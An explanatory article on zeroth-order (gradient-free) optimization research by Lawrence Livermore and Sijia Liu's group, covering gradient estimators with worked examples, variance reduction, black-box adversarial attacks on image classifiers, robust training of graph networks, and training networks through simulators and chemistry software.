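# Lawrence Livermore's research with Sijia Liu's group on zeroth-order optimization and robustness

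## The collaborators and how optimization without gradients works

Zeroth-order (ZO) optimization minimizes a function using only its values. Most machine learning relies on first-order (FO) optimization, which also uses the function's gradient, the list of slopes that shows how a small change in each variable affects the function. A ZO method estimates those slopes from differences between the function's values at nearby points. Bhavya Kailkhura, a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, and Sijia Liu, a professor at Michigan State University, have published together since 2015, and much of their joint work since 2018 concerns ZO methods. They have used these methods to test robustness, meaning whether a model keeps giving right answers when someone tampers with its inputs, and to train neural networks when the usual gradients are unavailable.

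### The people and institutions

Kailkhura belongs to the Center for Applied Scientific Computing (CASC), which LLNL describes as its point of contact with outside researchers in computing, applied mathematics and data science. CASC works on national security problems, including maintaining the US nuclear stockpile.

Liu and Kailkhura both earned doctorates in electrical and computer engineering at Syracuse University in 2016. Pramod Varshney, a signal-processing researcher there, co-advised Liu and wrote many papers with Kailkhura. Kailkhura's LLNL staff page, *Bhavya Kailkhura*, lists his thesis, *Distributed Inference and Learning with Adversarial Data*. The thesis was about how to reach sound decisions when someone has corrupted part of the evidence.

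Their first joint papers were about sensor networks. *Joint Sparsity Pattern Recovery with 1-bit Compressive Sensing in Sensor Networks* (Gupta, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2015) showed how several sensors can jointly locate the few nonzero entries of a signal while transmitting only the sign of each measurement. Liu's name is missing from the preprint, but the *BibTeX records* of dblp, a computer science bibliography, list him on the conference version of November 2015. *Measurement Matrix Design for Compressive Detection with Secrecy Guarantees* (Kailkhura, Liu and colleagues, 2015) designed compressed measurements that let a network detect a signal while limiting what an eavesdropper can learn. It appeared in a journal in 2016. Neither paper uses ZO optimization, but the eavesdropper is an early example of the adversaries in the later work.

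After Syracuse, Kailkhura returned to LLNL, where he had interned in 2015. He became a postdoctoral researcher there in 2016 and a staff scientist in 2018, according to LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, and now leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" area of the laboratory's Data Science Institute. According to his curriculum vitae, Liu went to the University of Michigan as a postdoctoral fellow in October 2016, to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab at IBM Research in January 2018, and to Michigan State in January 2021. He has also been affiliated with the IBM lab since October 2021.

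The joint papers of 2018 to 2020 were Livermore-IBM work with some university co-authors. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2018), for instance, had four authors at the IBM lab, Kailkhura at LLNL and one at the University of Michigan. The Michigan State link came later. In *Zeroth-Order Machine Learning for Flexible Integration of Domain Knowledge*, Diffenderfer credits an internal LLNL feasibility study, numbered among the projects of 2022, with establishing a collaboration with Liu's group. Kailkhura and Liu had by then been co-authors for about seven years, so the new tie was between the laboratory and the university.

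Liu's group at Michigan State is called OPTML, for Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning. The group says its long-term aim is to make AI systems scalable and trustworthy. Zeroth-order (ZO) methods are relevant to both goals. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation gave Liu a CAREER award for a project on ZO machine learning.

### Why Livermore wants methods without gradients

One reason is that LLNL classes many of its applications as "high regret", meaning that a faulty decision could endanger people or cost a great deal. Models for these applications have to withstand noisy data and deliberate manipulation, and their developers need ways to look for failures before deployment.

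The laboratory's other reason is its simulators. Gradients for neural networks normally come from backpropagation, which works backwards through a calculation and combines the derivatives of its successive operations. It cannot get past an operation that has no usable derivative. Scientific software often supplies no gradients, as Diffenderfer notes, and sometimes no gradient exists. For example, if a network corrects a fluid simulation's output and the simulation continues from the corrected state, backpropagation must pass through the simulator to carry the final error back to the network's weights.

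Rewriting the simulator to produce derivatives may mean reworking a large and trusted code. *Zeroth-Order SciML* (Tsaknakis, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) proposed leaving the software unchanged and comparing its outputs instead. In *Volume 34* of the LLNL Data Science Institute's newsletter (2024), Diffenderfer said that coming close to the quality of first-order training was welcome, but that handling pipelines without derivatives mattered more.

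### Black-box models and adversarial examples

A black-box model is one whose outputs an outsider can observe but whose weights and gradients are hidden. Each time the outsider submits an input and receives an output, that is one query. *Derivative-free optimization methods*, a review from Argonne National Laboratory, applies the same idea to simulations that return values without derivatives. The term refers to access, so a simulator is a black box to an optimizer that receives only its output, even if its programmers understand every line of the code.

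An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. If z is the original image and δ the alteration, the altered image is z + δ, and a common rule is that no entry of δ may exceed a small limit ε. An attacker with full access to the model can follow the gradient of its error with respect to the pixels, but one attacking a commercial image-recognition service can only query it. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a survey co-written by Kailkhura, gives Google's Cloud Vision as an example of such a service.

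Zeroth-order (ZO) optimization lets an attacker without access to a model's gradients search for an adversarial example. The search adjusts the changes to the pixels, δ, while the model's weights stay fixed. Developers can run the same search on their own systems to measure robustness, but a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

### Two ways to estimate a gradient

Let f be the function to minimize and θ a list of d variables, which might be pixel changes or network weights. The idea of replacing derivatives by differences of function values goes back to the 1950s. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepZero*, a later joint paper on training whole networks, write the two usual estimators in the following form. The randomized gradient estimate (RGE) is

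ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [ (f(θ + μuᵢ) − f(θ)) / μ ] uᵢ, for i = 1, …, q,

and the coordinate-wise gradient estimate (CGE) is

ĝ = Σⱼ [ (f(θ + μeⱼ) − f(θ)) / μ ] eⱼ, for j = 1, …, d.

Here μ, the smoothing step, is a small positive number. Each uᵢ is a random direction that changes all the variables at once, and q is the number of these directions. Each eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so CGE changes one variable at a time and estimates the slope with respect to that variable.

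For small μ, the fraction in the RGE formula is close to u·∇f, the slope of f along the direction u. Multiplying this number by u gives a list of d numbers, roughly (uuᵀ)∇f. A single estimate can be far from ∇f, but if the average of uuᵀ over all possible directions is the identity matrix, the estimates average out to the true gradient, up to a small error that depends on μ. Directions with entries drawn from a standard normal distribution meet this condition, and so do directions whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues instead draws directions of length 1, so its formula has an extra factor of d.

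Take f(x, y) = x² + 3y² at the point (1, 1), where f = 4, and let μ = 0.01. The true gradient is (2x, 6y) = (2, 6).

For CGE, one query gives f(1.01, 1) = 4.0201, so the slope in x is 0.0201 / 0.01 = 2.01. Another gives f(1, 1.01) = 4.0603, so the slope in y is 6.03. For RGE along (1, −1), the query gives f(1.01, 0.99) = 3.9604, so the slope along that direction is −0.0396 / 0.01 = −3.96. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives the estimate (−3.96, 3.96). The query counts in the table include the query at the starting point, which every estimate needs.

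| Estimate | Queries | Result | Distance from (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGE | 3 | (2.01, 6.03) | 0.03 |
| RGE along (1, −1) | 2 | (−3.96, 3.96) | 6.30 |
| RGE along (1, 1) | 2 | (8.04, 8.04) | 6.38 |
| Average of the two RGEs | 3 | (2.04, 6.00) | 0.04 |

Each single-direction estimate is off by about the length of the gradient itself (√40, or 6.32), and the estimate along (1, −1) has the wrong sign for x. But the two errors nearly cancel, so the average is almost as accurate as the CGE estimate.

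An older one-point estimator doesn't subtract the starting value and multiplies f(θ + μu)/μ directly by u. Along (1, −1), that would give (396.04, −396.04). Such estimates also average out eventually, but Liu and colleagues observe in the primer that their high variance slows convergence, and practitioners seldom use them.

### From estimate to update

A ZO algorithm repeats three steps, which the primer sets out as a general template:

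1. Estimate the gradient from queries near the current point.
2. Compute a descent direction m from the estimate. The simplest choice is the estimate itself. Other methods keep only its signs or combine it with earlier estimates.
3. Update the variables by θ_new = θ_old − ηm, where the learning rate η sets how far to move.

If the problem has limits, such as the bound ε on an adversarial change, the update must also bring the variables back within them. The loop is otherwise ordinary gradient descent with an estimate in place of the gradient, so researchers can adapt many first-order algorithms with small changes.

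In the example, a learning rate of 0.1 with the CGE result moves the point from (1, 1) to (0.799, 0.397), and f falls from 4 to 1.11. From the same starting point, the poor estimate along (1, −1) leads to (1.396, 0.604). This step moves x in the wrong direction, but the improvement in y is larger, so f still falls, to 3.04. In general, for small μ, the slope of f along a single-direction estimate is (u·∇f)², which is never negative, so a short enough step against the estimate does not go uphill.

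The step has to be short. With a learning rate of 0.3, the CGE update still lowers f, to 2.12, but the two single-direction estimates now overshoot and raise it, to 4.89 along (1, −1) and 7.97 along (1, 1). Noisy estimates require smaller steps and therefore more rounds of queries.

### The smoothing step

The CGE result has small errors, 0.01 and 0.03, because the function is curved and its slope changes slightly between one end of the step and the other. Halving μ would halve these errors. Querying on both sides of the point, at θ + μeⱼ and θ − μeⱼ, removes them for this function but requires four queries instead of three.

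Making μ too small magnifies the noise in real function values, which comes from rounding or from randomness in the system. If each value of f could be wrong by 0.001, the difference between two values could be wrong by 0.002. Dividing by μ = 0.01 turns this into an error of up to 0.2 in a slope, which is tolerable. With μ = 0.0001, the error could reach 20, more than three times the larger of the true slopes. The user has to choose a μ small enough to approximate the slopes well but large enough to limit the effect of noise, and the right value depends on both the noise and the function.

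With normally distributed directions, the average RGE estimate is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of f, hence the name "smoothing". The blurred function's value at each point is a weighted average of f over the points around it. A larger μ blurs f more and moves that gradient further from the true one.

### Variance and the price in queries

The main weakness of RGE is variance, the scatter of the random estimates around their average. The average in the table is good partly because the two directions, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are perpendicular and together cover the whole plane. Two directions chosen by independent coin tosses would lie along the same line half the time, and averaging would then leave the error about as large as before.

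The error grows with the number of variables, d. For coin-toss directions and a negligible μ, the squared error of a single-direction estimate averages (d − 1)‖∇f‖², where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. In the table's example, d = 2 and this average is 40, which agrees with the distances of about 6.3, the square root of 40. With a million variables, the typical error is about 1,000 times as long as the gradient. Shrinking μ does not reduce it. Averaging over q independent directions divides the squared error by q, so q has to grow in proportion to d to keep the accuracy steady.

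CGE has no such scatter because it isn't random, but it needs d + 1 queries for every estimate, against q + 1 for RGE. A colour image 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 numbers, so one CGE of the gradient with respect to its pixels takes 150,529 queries, while a single-direction RGE takes two. Someone who can make about d queries per update does better with CGE, and Liu and colleagues suggest in the primer switching to it at that point. Someone who pays for each query, or has a limit on requests, may prefer many rough updates to a few accurate ones.

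Using rough updates does not remove the dependence on the dimension d, however. In their 2018 analysis, Liu and colleagues set the learning rate in proportion to 1/d. The standard error bound for the basic ZO version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training networks, shrinks as √d/√T after T updates, compared with 1/√T for the FO version. The ZO method may therefore need d times as many updates to reach the same bound. These are upper bounds, and the error on a particular problem may be smaller. Under some conditions, the dependence on d becomes much weaker if only a few variables affect f, since most of the gradient is then zero. Neural networks do not usually have this property, and Chen and colleagues later used pruning, which removes weights or leaves them out of the updates, to reduce the number of weights the estimator has to perturb.

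## 2018 to 2020: variance reduction, black-box attacks and the primer

### Correcting noisy estimates

In a paper at the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the noise in ZO gradient estimates by borrowing a first-order method, stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG). SVRG suits functions that are averages over n data examples, f = (1/n) Σ fᵢ, as most training losses are. Computing the full gradient of such a function requires a pass through all the data. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a mini-batch of b random examples at each step, which gives a gradient that is right on average but noisy.

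SVRG makes an occasional full pass and uses it to correct the steps in between. It computes the full gradient at a reference point θ₀ and then, for the next m steps, moves against

g = ∇f_B(θ) − [∇f_B(θ₀) − ∇f(θ₀)],

where f_B is the average over the mini-batch B. The bracket is the error of this particular mini-batch at θ₀. While θ is still close to θ₀, the mini-batch has nearly the same error at θ, so the subtraction removes most of it. Over all possible mini-batches the bracket averages to zero, which leaves g an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. After m steps the current point becomes the new reference. With true gradients, the correction improves the error bound after T updates from 1/√T to 1/T.

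ZO-SVRG, the method in the 2018 paper, replaces all these gradients with ZO estimates. Smoothing makes g biased, though only slightly if μ is small. The random directions cause larger errors. When θ = θ₀, the true gradients ∇f_B(θ) and ∇f_B(θ₀) cancel exactly, but two random estimates of the same gradient can differ widely. In the earlier example, f = x² + 3y² at (1, 1), the two random directions gave estimates of (−3.96, 3.96) and (8.04, 8.04). Their difference should be zero, but it is (−12.00, −4.08), about twice as long as the gradient. As a result, the paper's bound on the size of g contains a term proportional to dσ²/b that does not vanish as θ approaches θ₀. Here σ² measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary.

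Liu and colleagues proved error bounds that depend on the estimator. They measured error as the average squared length of the gradient at the point the algorithm returns, which is zero at minima and other flat points. The table omits constant factors and assumes b < n. S is the number of full passes through the data.

| Method | Estimator | Error bound | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD (earlier method) | RGE, one direction | √d/√T | bT |
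| ZO-SVRG | RGE, one direction | d/T + 1/b | nS + bT |
| ZO-SVRG-Ave | RGE, q directions | d/T + 1/(b·min(d, q)) | q(nS + bT) |
| ZO-SVRG-Coord | CGE | d/T | d(nS + bT) |

The extra 1/b term does not shrink with more updates, so basic ZO-SVRG may get near a flat point without converging to it. Larger mini-batches and averaging over q directions both reduce the term. Using all the data at every step removes it, but the method is then plain ZO gradient descent. CGE also removes it, but needs d times as many queries. Ignoring constants, the d/T part is better than ZO-SGD's bound only when T exceeds d. The paper did not prove that the bounds are tight.

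The paper's first experiment came from materials science. A simulator based on density functional theory, a way of calculating the electronic structure of materials, had labelled 1,000 crystalline compounds as conductors or insulators. The algorithms fitted 145 parameters, one for each chemical feature, on 500 of the compounds and were tested on the other 500. After 7.3 million queries, ZO-SVRG misclassified 11.18% of the test compounds, ZO-SGD 12.56%, ZO-SVRG-Ave 15.26% and ZO-SVRG-Coord 20.67%. ZO-SVRG-Coord had the best bound per update but came last because it used up its queries in 50 epochs of 50 updates each, while ZO-SGD ran for 14,600 epochs. ZO-SVRG's lead over ZO-SGD was about seven compounds, and it needed mini-batches of 40 to achieve it.

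The goal of the second experiment was to find a single change that would make a network misread ten images of the same handwritten digit. The 784-pixel images came from MNIST, a standard collection, and the network was 99.4% accurate on normal images. ZO-SVRG-Ave took fewer updates than ZO-SGD, but to reach the same loss it needed roughly 30 times as many queries with q = 10, 77 times with q = 20 and 380 times with q = 30. Its final changes were less visible, with a length (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) of 3.67 with q = 30, compared with 5.22 for ZO-SGD. ZO-SGD was therefore the better choice if queries were limited and a rougher result was acceptable.

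The coordinate version, ZO-SVRG-Coord, looked weak in theory partly because of how it had been analysed. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2019) reanalysed it in *Improved Zeroth-Order Variance Reduced Algorithms and Analysis for Nonconvex Optimization* and showed that it outperforms ZO-SGD and ZO gradient descent. They also designed a variant that combines coordinate-wise and random estimates.

### Black-box attacks with fewer queries

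Pin-Yu Chen of IBM, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had already used ZO optimization to attack image classifiers. Attackers without access to a model's gradients had usually trained a substitute model, attacked that, and hoped the same images would fool the target. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) instead estimated the target's own gradient. On MNIST, ZOO made the classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong label in 98.9% of attempts, compared with 26.7% for the better of two substitute attacks.

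A two-sided CGE over all 268,203 inputs of Inception-v3, a large image classifier, would take 536,406 queries. To use fewer, ZOO updated 128 values at a time and searched first among coarse changes to the image. It fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, when any wrong label counted as success.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples*, reduced the number of queries by splitting the problem. An adversarial change δ has to fool the model, stay small overall and keep every pixel within its limits, but only fooling the model requires queries. The paper appeared at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. Its first author was at Northeastern University, and it lists Kailkhura under a Syracuse University address.

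The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a form of operator splitting, exploits this by keeping two copies of the change, δ and w, and requiring them to agree:

minimize f(z + δ) + γ‖w‖², subject to w = δ and the pixel limits on w.

Here z is the original image, f is low when the model gives the wrong answer, and γ sets the penalty on large changes. Each round updates the copies in turn. The w-step needs no queries, because a formula gives the best value for each pixel separately by scaling the change down a little and cutting it off at the limit. The δ-step lowers f while keeping δ near w. Solving this step fully could take thousands of gradient estimates, so Zhao and colleagues replaced f with a linear approximation around the current δ. Each round then needs only one RGE with 20 directions, which takes 21 queries. Finally, the method updates a set of multipliers, which record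 the disagreement between the copies and pull them together in the next round.

Splitting also makes it easy to measure the size of the perturbation differently, since the penalty appears only in the w-step. In tests on MNIST, penalizing the squared length changed 483 pixels on average. Penalizing the number of altered pixels reduced this to 18.5, although the individual changes were much larger.

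### Scores, decisions and realistic budgets

The information each query returns matters as much as the number of queries. An attacker with access to scores receives a probability for every class, and a slight change to the image usually changes the loss f slightly. If the model returns only its decision, the attacker sees just the winning label. The loss then takes one of two values, and most small changes to the image leave it unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero.

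For decision-only attacks, Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's decision over randomly perturbed copies of the image, which turns the sudden jump between labels into a gradual slope. They started from an image that already had the desired label and worked back towards the original. They therefore counted the queries needed to make the change small, whereas for score-based attacks they counted queries only until the first success.

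In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) had argued that real systems often restrict queries, scores or both, and built attacks for such conditions. Zhao and colleagues used two of these attacks as comparisons on ImageNet. They tested ZO-ADMM, the ZO version of their method, on 1,800 image-and-label pairs from MNIST and another 1,800 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On ImageNet they used 100 images, with nine random target labels for each in the targeted tests. The table shows success rates and average numbers of queries. The boundary attack is an earlier decision-only method that takes a random walk.

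| Test | Access | ZO-ADMM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, chosen label | Scores | 98.3%, 494 | ZOO: 98.8%, 12,161 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | Scores | 98.7%, 421 | ZOO: 97.6%, 9,982 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Scores | 98%, 891 | ZOO: 90%, 15,631 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | Scores | 97%, 16,058 | Ilyas and colleagues: 98%, 34,128 |
| MNIST, chosen label | Decisions | 100%, 7,603 | Boundary attack: 99%, 25,328 |
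| CIFAR-10, chosen label | Decisions | 100%, 6,213 | Boundary attack: 100%, 16,720 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | Decisions | 94%, 1.52 million | Ilyas and colleagues: 92%, 1.89 million |

The paper's headline 99.2% reduction in queries for targeted ImageNet attacks is relative to ZOO, which needed 2.11 million. Compared with the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the reduction is about 50%. One comparison in the appendix lists 160,000 queries for ZO-ADMM, but another lists 16,390 for what seems to be the same test, so the larger figure is probably a factor-of-ten error.

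Zhao and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimization for the δ-step. This method builds a statistical model of the loss from past queries and uses it to choose the next query. On MNIST it took 52 queries on average, but the success rate fell to 87% and the changes to the images were about four times as large. Starting with Bayesian optimization and finishing with ZO estimates took 380 queries to match ZO-ADMM's distortion.

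Whether an attacker could make these queries depends on the system. At one query a second, 891 queries take 15 minutes and 1.52 million take more than 17 days. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, list rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion as practical constraints. They also note that some services return only a label, such as a face-recognition tool that answers match or no match. However, an attacker may have a copy of the model on hardware that hides its weights but allows unlimited queries. Ilyas and colleagues carried out a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service despite its restrictions, so limiting access makes attacks harder but does not by itself prevent them.

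Developers testing their own systems can usually make as many queries as their computers allow. If they have the weights, they can also use backpropagation, which takes far less computation, so black-box tests matter most for bought-in models and for systems with parts that have no derivatives. The 2019 tests used ordinary classifiers, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on models with defences.

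ZO gradient estimation has also become less competitive as an attack method. Random search, which tries changes to the input and keeps the ones that help, tends to work better when the limit on the change is fixed in advance. According to Suya and colleagues, ZO gradient estimation still does better when the aim is to make the change as small as possible.

### Training graph networks to resist attack

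The collaborators turned from attack to defence in a paper at the 2020 ICASSP signal-processing conference. *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. An attacker can mislead such a network by adding or removing links. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply to the links because each is either present or absent, so earlier methods had to treat them as fractions and convert the result back.

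Xu and colleagues used the gradient to rank possible changes to a graph's links, then made the most damaging ones. Their zeroth-order version of the attack flipped a random group of links and kept the flips if the loss rose. They then trained the neural network on the altered graphs, a defence known as adversarial training.

On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, the gradient-ranked attack raised the error of an undefended network from 18.2% to 25.8%. After robust training, the error under the same attack was 20.4%, and the error on the unaltered graph stayed at about 18%. Under a stronger attack from earlier work, the error was 28.0% before the training and 22.7% after it. Training on that stronger attack gave similar protection but took more computation. These defence results all come from gradient-based methods. The paper tested the ZO version only as an attack. It was slightly weaker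 than the gradient-ranked attack but faster, taking 21 seconds rather than 36 on Citeseer, another citation network.

### The 2020 primer

By 2020 most of the standard first-order algorithms had ZO counterparts, and the analyses of these used different assumptions and measures of success. That year Liu and colleagues published a primer in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* that sorted the ZO algorithms by which of their three shared steps (estimate, direction, update) they differ in.

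For problems without constraints, the algorithms differ mainly in how they choose a direction. ZO-SGD follows the estimate directly, ZO-signSGD keeps only the signs, ZO-SVRG adds its correction, and ZO-Hess rescales the estimate using the function's curvature. For problems with constraints, they differ mostly in the update. ZO-PSGD, for example, takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest permitted point. ZO-AdaMM changes both the direction, by carrying over momentum from earlier steps, and the update, by adapting the learning rate. The primer separately covers problems that combine a black-box function with a known penalty, which ADMM handles, and problems spread over several computers or with an opponent working against the optimizer.

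The primer's convergence comparison covers 14 methods. Several share ZO-SGD's bound, and the bounds that look better come with conditions. ZO-AdaMM's is d/T + d/b, where b is now the number of random directions, so the second term stays small only if b grows with the number of variables. ZO-Hess converges exponentially fast, but only for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere like a bowl, and neural-network losses do not. The bounds also measure different kinds of error. For convex problems the error is usually the gap to the best possible value, and for others it is often the squared length of the gradient, so the comparison is more useful for seeing what each method requires than for ranking the methods.

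In a small robustness test in the primer, Liu and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on a few ImageNet images, counting any wrong label as a success. The choice of method greatly affected both the number of queries and the size of the change to the image. For a picture of a brambling, ZO-PSGD succeeded after 7,640 queries with a change of length 35.2, while ZO-AdaMM took 53,300 queries but needed a change of only 8.1. Average query counts can hide large differences between images, since the same two methods took only 50 and 540 queries for a picture of a fly.

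The primer applies nearly the same search to explaining a model's decisions. A contrastive explanation identifies a minimal part of the input that is enough to keep the decision, and a minimal change that would reverse it. In one example, the search found that a neural network would have approved a loan application it had turned down if the applicant's risk-marker score had been 72 instead of 65, the average age of the accounts 68 months instead of 52, and the latest credit inquiry three months old instead of two. Such a change is mathematically close to an adversarial example, but it is meant to be shown to the applicant.

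In sensor management, by contrast, the gradient can be computed. The task is to choose which sensors to switch on to estimate a quantity accurately, and computing the gradient requires repeatedly inverting large matrices. Liu had developed a ZO version of ADMM with Alfred Hero of the University of Michigan and others that avoids these inversions. It converged more slowly than the first-order version but chose sensors that gave almost the same estimation error. Kailkhura was not an author of that earlier work.

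The primer put attacks, explanations and sensor selection into one framework. Within it, a new application needs a new loss function and perhaps a different update rule, but not a new theory. The primer also made a case for zeroth-order methods over older derivative-free software. COBYLA, a widely available solver, accepts at most 65,536 variables, which is fewer than the number of pixel values in a typical ImageNet image.

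Images were still about the largest problems in the primer's own experiments. The remedies it reviewed for the slowdown in high dimensions depend on special structure in the problem. It left open how to find the best possible rates for most constrained problems, and how to work directly with discrete variables such as text and graphs. Another open question was how to combine ZO estimates with automatic differentiation, the general technique behind backpropagation. Liu and colleagues suggested that software could differentiate every operation that allows it and use ZO estimates only for the rest.

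## 2022 to 2024: simulators, pruning and the training of whole networks

### Training through chemistry software

In 2022 Tsaknakis and colleagues tried the primer's idea of combining backpropagation with ZO estimates on a chain of programs that predicts the properties of molecules. A generative neural network encodes a molecule as 56 numbers and decodes them back into a molecule. RDKit, a chemistry library, takes the decoded molecule as text and returns a graph of its atoms and bonds, labelled with calculated chemical features. A graph neural network then predicts a property from this graph.

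RDKit blocks backpropagation between the two networks, so researchers usually train them separately, and the encoder never learns which features of a molecule matter for the property. Estimating RDKit's slope directly doesn't work either, because a ZO estimate compares G(x + μu) with G(x). Here x is a piece of text, which can't be moved a small step in a direction u, and the outputs are graphs, which can't be subtracted in any obvious way.

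Tsaknakis and colleagues solved this by treating the decoder, RDKit and the early layers of the predictor as a single black box. Its input is the 56 numbers from the encoder and its output is another list of numbers, so finite differences make sense. The chain rule then gives the encoder's training signal as a product of three slopes. Backpropagation computes the slopes of the encoder and of the predictor's last layers, and a ZO method estimates the slope of the black box between them. RDKit's code stays unchanged. Tsaknakis and colleagues call the estimator coordinate-wise, but their formula uses random Gaussian directions, as RGE does. In the experiments they kept the decoder's weights fixed, so the ZO estimate involved only 56 variables per molecule.

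The researchers started with separately trained networks whose predictions had stopped improving, then trained the encoder and predictor together through RDKit. With 5,500 training molecules from the ZINC database, the typical error in predicting a measure based on how a molecule divides between water and oil fell from 1.83 to 1.66. For heat of formation, with 5,600 training molecules, the error fell only from 53 to 52.2, which could be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs.

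The share of molecules that the generative network reproduced exactly also fell, from 4.59% to 3.97% on ZINC and from 22.5% to 15.5% on the other dataset. Tsaknakis and colleagues regarded this as secondary, but the predictor works from the decoded molecule, so in most cases its input was not the original molecule. Training was also slow, mainly because decoding an unfamiliar molecule takes a long time.

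At Livermore, Diffenderfer's 2022 feasibility study used ZO methods to train a network that corrects a fluid simulation. The network's average error on test data was 17 times lower than that of a network trained with the baseline technique. The study covered one application, but in *ForwardProp is a Novel Gradient-Free Learning Paradigm for Integrating Deep Neural Nets*, Diffenderfer set the follow-on project a wider goal of training networks coupled to any existing simulation code. That project helped fund DeepZero. Training all of a network's weights with ZO methods involves far more than 56 variables, and the feasibility study had found that using sparse networks, which have few active weights, reduced the computation needed.

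### What each side knew about pruning

Livermore and OPTML had each studied pruning before DeepZero, in papers with no authors in common. In the all-Livermore paper *A Winning Hand* (2021), Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether compressing a network makes it fragile. They removed between 50% and 95% of the weights using six methods and tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions.

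Traditional pruning, during or after ordinary training, reduced robustness, especially when it removed most of the weights. Robustness here means resistance to natural corruption, not to an adversary. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network already contains a small subnetwork that can be trained to match the whole. Methods based on it roughly preserved accuracy and often improved robustness. Two of them never adjust the weights and only choose which random ones to keep. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura had developed one of these two in a paper that Kailkhura lists, in *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, among the results of the same Livermore project.

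OPTML worked on making pruning faster. The standard way to find a good subnetwork is to remove a few weights, retrain and repeat. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, removing 74% of the weights this way took six rounds and about three times as long as training the original network. In *Advancing Model Pruning via Bi-level Optimization*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) treated the task as two nested problems, with the outer one choosing which weights to keep and the inner one retraining them. Their method was two to seven times faster than the standard one at the same accuracy and sparsity.

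All these methods use gradients to decide what to keep, so they could not be applied directly to a system that returns only function values.

### Why DeepZero perturbs one weight at a time

Chen and colleagues, from Michigan State, Livermore and the University of California, Santa Barbara, presented DeepZero at the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference. They aimed to train a network from random weights using only forward passes, which run the network from input to output.

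To choose an estimator, they trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with RGE and with CGE. They gave RGE as many random directions as there were weights (q = d) so that both methods used the same number of queries. CGE came close to first-order accuracy, while RGE fell well short. RGE's random error, which CGE does not have, explains most of the gap. According to RGE's error formula, this error is still about as large as the gradient when q = d, regardless of the network's size.

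CGE was also faster. On a network with 12,610 weights, an update took about 16 seconds with CGE and 40 with RGE. The forward passes took nearly the same time in both. Most of the difference came from RGE generating a random number for every weight at every query and adding it to the network. RGE with very few directions can be enough to fine-tune a pretrained language model, but Chen and colleagues were training networks from scratch.

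### Scoring weights with function values

DeepZero's main test used a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights. Estimating its gradient once with CGE takes one query per weight plus one more, and each query is a forward pass on a batch of images. Because CGE treats every weight separately, leaving a weight out saves one query. The difficulty is choosing which weights to leave out without having gradients.

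Chen and colleagues adapted GraSP (gradient signal preservation), a method for pruning untrained networks. GraSP keeps the weights whose removal would most reduce the squared length of the loss gradient, which measures how quickly the loss falls at the start of gradient descent.

The slope of ‖g‖² with respect to the weights is 2Hg. Removing weight θⱼ means moving it to zero, a change of −θⱼ, so ‖g‖² changes by roughly −2θⱼ(Hg)ⱼ. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking, and without it the scores are

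S = −θ ⊙ (Hg),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The most negative scores mark the weights to keep.

Computing H for a whole network would be very expensive, but the formula needs only Hg, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along g. A finite difference between two gradients approximates it:

Hg ≈ [∇ℓ(θ + μg) − ∇ℓ(θ)] / μ.

Replacing each gradient with a ZO estimate gives ZO-GraSP, which uses nothing but function values:

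Ŝ = −θ ⊙ [∇̂ℓ(θ + μĝ) − ∇̂ℓ(θ)] / μ.

For the earlier example, f = x² + 3y² at (1, 1), the exact scores are −4 for x and −36 for y. Two CGE estimates with μ = 0.01 give −4.02 and −36.18, so a method that keeps only one variable would keep y.

For ResNet-20, ZO-GraSP uses RGE with 192 directions, so each estimate takes 193 queries. Scoring the whole network takes two estimates, or 386 queries, and is done once, before training. By the error formula, the error in each estimate is typically about 37 times as long as the gradient, but the scores were still useful for choosing which weights to prune. Chen and colleagues pruned 90% of the weights in three ways and trained the rest with ordinary gradients. Accuracy was 86.55% after random pruning, 88.08% after ZO-GraSP and 88.55% after the first-order GraSP. A likely reason is that the number of weights kept in each layer matters more than which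 ones they are, and a total over thousands of noisy scores is steadier than any single score.

### Sparse updates

In DeepZero, Chen and colleagues ran ZO-GraSP once and used those layer totals to set the fraction of weights to perturb in each layer. At intervals during training, they chose new weights at random while keeping these fractions fixed. At each step the method estimates slopes for the selected weights and updates only those, but all the weights stay in the network and most are updated over the course of training. Pruning the network heavily at the start and training only the remaining weights would have reduced accuracy, and rerunning ZO-GraSP at every step would have required extra queries.

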